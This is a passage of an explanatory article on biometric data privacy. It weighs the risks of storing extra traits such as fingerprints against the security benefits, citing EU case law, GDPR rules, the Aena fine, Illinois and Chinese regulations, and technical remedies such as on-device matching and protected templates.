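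Fingerprints carry the least extra information. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that they do not in themselves give an overview of someone's private life, according to extracts published by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, *CJEU Case C-61/22 / Judgment*, 2024). Their main risk is that they can be used to link records.

### Linking records

A person's face is the same for every camera, whereas their passwords can differ between accounts. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, advises treating traits such as the face as permanent and impossible to revoke in its *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024).

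Storing several biometric traits together makes it easier to link a person's records across databases. If a gym holds only fingerprints and a shop holds only faces, nobody can match their records by biometrics, but anyone who obtains a third database with both traits for the same people can use it to connect the two.

The second trait also makes large searches more accurate. Suppose someone compares a million faces in one database with a million in another. That takes a trillion comparisons, and a matcher with a false match rate of one in a million would produce about a million false links. If both databases also held fingerprints, and the fingerprint matcher accepted one stranger in 10,000, only about 100 false links would pass both checks. (This assumes independent errors, and that the searcher has the original images or that both databases use the same software, since different networks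 produce incompatible templates.)

Governments sometimes link records on purpose. Biometric Update's *European Council sets regulatory framework for biometric data sharing between authorities* reported that in 2019 the EU adopted rules for a shared service that matches faces and fingerprints across its border, police and justice systems, and for a tool that detects people with several identities.

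### The New York hospital breach

NYC Health + Hospitals' *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) reports that an intruder copied files from the city's public hospital system between about 25 November 2025 and 11 February 2026. The hospitals noticed the intrusion on 2 February, and believe the intruder may have got in through a security breach at an outside vendor. The copied data included fingerprints and palm prints, as well as medical records, Social Security numbers and bank details.

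The breach affected at least 1.8 million people, according to The Next Web's *Hackers stole fingerprints and medical data from 1.8 million people*. The number whose fingerprints were taken may be much smaller, since the hospitals say the breach did not involve every kind of data for every person.

The hospitals offered two years of credit monitoring and advised people to change any exposed passwords, but had no equivalent advice for fingerprints. A stolen print stays valid for decades, far longer than the monitoring lasts.

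### The GDPR's test

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The ban covers both verification and identification.

A depth reading that only helps to decide whether a face is live may fall outside Article 9 of the GDPR, because it does not identify anyone. If it relates to an identifiable person, it is still personal data and the rest of the GDPR applies. If the same reading also feeds the matcher, Article 9 clearly covers it. Connecting an extra sensor to the matcher therefore brings stricter legal duties, along with better protection against a live attacker in patterned glasses.

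Even with consent, an operator may collect only the data necessary for its purpose, under the principle of data minimisation. The Court of Justice applies a similar test to laws that limit privacy. Such a law must serve a recognised aim and be suited to it, there must be no less intrusive way to achieve that aim equally well, and its harm must not be disproportionate to its benefit.

The Court applied this test to a second trait in 2024. A German citizen had sued after the city of Wiesbaden refused to issue him an identity card without fingerprints. EU rules required two prints as well as a facial image on the card's chip. The German court that referred the case had doubts about the rule because it could affect 370 million people, while authorities had detected only 38,870 fraudulent cards between 2013 and 2017, and the number was falling. That is about one fraudulent card a year for every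 48,000 people affected, not counting undetected fakes.

The Court nevertheless upheld the fingerprint requirement, reasoning that a facial image alone is less effective because age, illness or surgery can change a face. But it struck down the regulation itself because lawmakers had used the wrong procedure (Pingen, 2024, *ECJ Ruling on Fingerprints in Identity Cards*).

The replacement, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1208* (2025), keeps both traits but limits their use. Officials should check the face first and the fingerprints only if doubt remains. They may not retain the prints they read, and issuing offices must erase their copies within 90 days unless another law requires the data. The regulation gives no legal basis for a central database, although national law may provide that basis.

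The case gives limited support to fingerprint checks in other settings. It concerned forged documents and faces that change over time, so a company could not rely on it to argue that adversarial glasses justify fingerprinting all its customers.

### Regulators' decisions on airports

In its 2024 opinion, the Board considered four ways of using face recognition to speed passengers through airports.

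| Where the template is stored | Who controls access to it | How long it is kept | Compatible with the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's phone or on paper | The passenger | For example, until the passport expires | Yes, in principle |
| In an airport database, encrypted | The passenger, who holds a key | For example, up to a year after the last flight | Yes, in principle, if the airport can justify the period |
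| In an airport database, encrypted | The airport | Typically 48 hours | No |
| In an airline's cloud, encrypted | The airline | Possibly as long as the account exists | No |

The Board rejected a database kept for two days but could accept one kept for a year if each passenger held the key to their own data. The first two designs also verify a claimed identity, while the others compare each face with all those stored.

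Any operator would still have to show that no less intrusive method works as well. If the law does not require staff to check a passenger's identity document, the Board considers a face check excessive.

In the phone-based design, each passenger must also present a personal code, which the Board counts as a second factor. An attacker wearing adversarial glasses would need the victim's code as well as a matching face. A code or registered device is therefore a less intrusive alternative to a second biometric trait, except against a thief who already has the victim's phone. The Board also lists protection against presentation attacks among the minimum safeguards, so data protection law can require a liveness check.

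The opinion covers faster boarding, a modest benefit, and excludes border control. A scheme with a serious security purpose might justify more intrusion.

In November 2025, Spain's data protection agency fined the airport operator Aena €10,043,002 for using face recognition without a valid assessment of its necessity, suitability and proportionality, according to Majorca Daily Bulletin's *Data Protection Agency fines Spain airport authority €10 million* (2025). GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2962* (2025) lists the fine as the largest of 1,071 in Spain. The agency also ordered Aena to suspend the system and raised concerns about the system's central storage, according to Security Today's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*.

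Aena (2025) replied that the case rests on an alleged breach of a formal duty. It called the fine disproportionate and announced an appeal. The company says no data leaked. The fine was for the inadequate assessment, so it does not mean that biometric boarding is always unlawful.

The European Commission has proposed a new exception to Article 9 for verification in which both the biometric data and the means of checking them stay under the person's sole control. The legal news site Lexgo reports that the Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor welcomed the idea. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they also want the text to make clear that operators should use less intrusive methods where reasonable. The two bodies adopted their opinion on 10 February 2026, and negotiations continued that spring, according to the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.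 EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, objects that companies could use biometric data merely by saying that it stays under the person's control.

### Arguments for and against collecting more

One argument for stronger checks is that weak ones also harm privacy, because an impostor who gets into an account can read everything in it. In a case about identity cards, the Court of Justice similarly found that fingerprints can help protect privacy by preventing identity theft. The GDPR also requires security appropriate to the risk. The law firm ECIJA (2025) notes that Spain's data protection agency has repeatedly recognised biometric access control as more effective than cards or passwords.

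The data minimisation objection is that operators collect data from everybody to stop a few attackers, often without showing that this works. In EDRi's *Mandatory fingerprints on IDs will be up for re-negotiation*, the German group Digitalcourage argues that nobody has proved that fingerprints make identity cards harder to forge. It adds that even if they did, there are less invasive methods, such as more complex printing.

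The disagreement is largely about evidence, and which safeguards are justified depends on the attack. Software alone can sometimes stop a printed photo. Adversarial glasses may justify a compulsory fingerprint check, or only a registered device if the attacker is working remotely. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, also takes a case-by-case view. It holds that a site's status as a public facility does not automatically justify biometrics, and that an impact assessment must demonstrate the need.

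### Illinois and China

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company must explain in writing what it collects and why, and obtain a written release, before it takes a fingerprint, voiceprint, iris scan or scan of face geometry. It must destroy the data once that purpose is fulfilled, and no later than three years after its last contact with the person. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, though a 2024 amendment stopped them from claiming separately for every scan.

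The Illinois law does not require a company to show that it needs the data or to offer another way to get in. An employer may make the release a condition of employment, whereas consent under the GDPR is invalid if refusing it has negative consequences. A depth map probably counts as a scan of face geometry, but it is less clear whether the law would cover a thermal image used only for a liveness check.

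Article 10 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), in force since June 2025, prohibits using face recognition as the only means of verifying identity where other methods achieve the same purpose. Anyone who refuses a face check must get a reasonable and convenient alternative.

This rule protects choice but does not require stronger security. An operator can comply by accepting either a face or a password, so an attacker with a good fake face would choose the face check. The other rules mostly favour local storage. Face data must stay in the recognition device and off the internet, unless another law applies or the person gives separate consent. Operators who store the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities. However, the measures encourage operators to verify people through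 national databases, which reduces the copies that companies hold but concentrates the checks under state control. The measures do not apply to research or algorithm training.

### Matching on the device

The simplest technical remedy is to store the biometric template on the user's phone and send the operator only a yes or no for each match. A breach of the operator's servers then exposes no biometric data, and a stolen phone exposes only its owner's data.

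With on-device matching, the operator has to trust the phone's result, and protection depends on the phone's security. The operator also cannot detect that one person has enrolled twice under different names, because nobody can compare the templates.

### Protected templates

Systems store passwords as hashes, scrambled values that change completely if a single character changes. Hashing does not work for faces, because two pictures of the same face never give exactly the same vector. The standard ISO/IEC 24745 therefore sets goals for protected templates. Nobody should be able to reconstruct the biometric trait from a template or link two templates of the same person in different databases, and the operator should be able to cancel a template and issue another.

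One method rotates every vector by the same secret amount, which leaves the angle between any two vectors unchanged. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. After a quarter turn they become (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), and their similarity is still 0.96. If another database stores (4, 3) after a half turn, as (−4, −3), its similarity to (−3, 4) is 0, so the two records no longer appear to match. After a breach, the operator can change the rotation.

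A thief who also steals the secret rotation can reverse it. Even if the method is irreversible, a thief who has the template and the software can test faces against it without any limit on attempts. At a false match rate of one in a million, about a million different faces should be enough to find a match. That makes the template about as hard to guess as a random 20-bit key, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

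A second biometric trait could help protect stored templates, and Singh and colleagues describe cryptographic systems that combine several traits for this purpose. If a face matcher accepts one stranger in a million and a fingerprint matcher accepts one in 10,000, a thief would need about ten billion tries to break a template that can be tested only with both traits together. Two separately protected templates would take only about 1,010,000 tries, because the thief can attack them one at a time. But the combined template locks out anyone with an injured finger, unless the operator also stores a weaker template for them.

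Replacing a biometric template does not change the trait it was made from, so a thief's moulded copy of a finger will match the new template too.

### Matching encrypted data

Some forms of encryption let a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. The server could multiply and add the encrypted entries of two templates to get an encrypted score that only the key holder can open. Wang and colleagues report that using the most general form naively on one server is prohibitively slow. Their two-server protocol for hiding which traits a user presented is much faster, but it requires that the two servers do not collude. The service provider must also never see the phone's messages to the servers, because the provider knows the random numbers that mask the data.

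Encryption can also help detect duplicate enrolments. Wang and colleagues mention Janus, a system that uses fingerprints, irises or faces to check whether someone has already registered for aid, and reveals only a yes or no answer.

### Deleting sensor readings

A liveness check needs its depth map, thermal image or echo only until it reaches a decision. The Board recommends deleting biometric data, including copies in memory and backups, as soon as a passenger passes the checkpoint, and preventing its reuse for training.

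Deletion weakens security, because developers need examples of new fakes to improve their detectors. An operator could keep rejected attempts for a short time, but some of them will come from genuine users. Users also cannot easily check that their data has been deleted. Kimery (2026), in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*, reports that a vendor of biometric checkpoints for US airport security could extract travellers' passport and driving licence images without the agency knowing.

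### An extra sensor or a second trait

These remedies suggest that the place of storage matters more than the number of measurements.

| Layer | What the operator keeps | Can it detect someone enrolled under two names? |
|---|---|---|
| Depth reading, deleted on the phone after the liveness check | The result | No |
| Fingerprint template on the phone | The result | No |
| Fingerprints on an identity card's chip, read and then deleted | The result | No |
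| Fingerprints in a central database | Everyone's prints or templates | Yes |

If a thief copies the operator's data, the first three designs expose no face or finger data, while the fourth can expose all of it. An extra sensor on the phone can therefore put privacy at far less risk than a second biometric trait stored in a central database. Sensor data are also of little use to an attacker once the phone deletes them, whereas a stored fingerprint stays useful for the person's lifetime.

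The sensor protects less against an adversarial accessory, however, if only the liveness check uses its data. A fingerprint matched on the phone protects better with a similar loss of privacy, as long as the fingerprint is compulsory. The hardest case is an office that issues licences or visas and has to find people who apply under several names. It needs to compare each applicant with everyone else, so it cannot leave the data with the applicants, and every trait it adds makes a breach more harmful.
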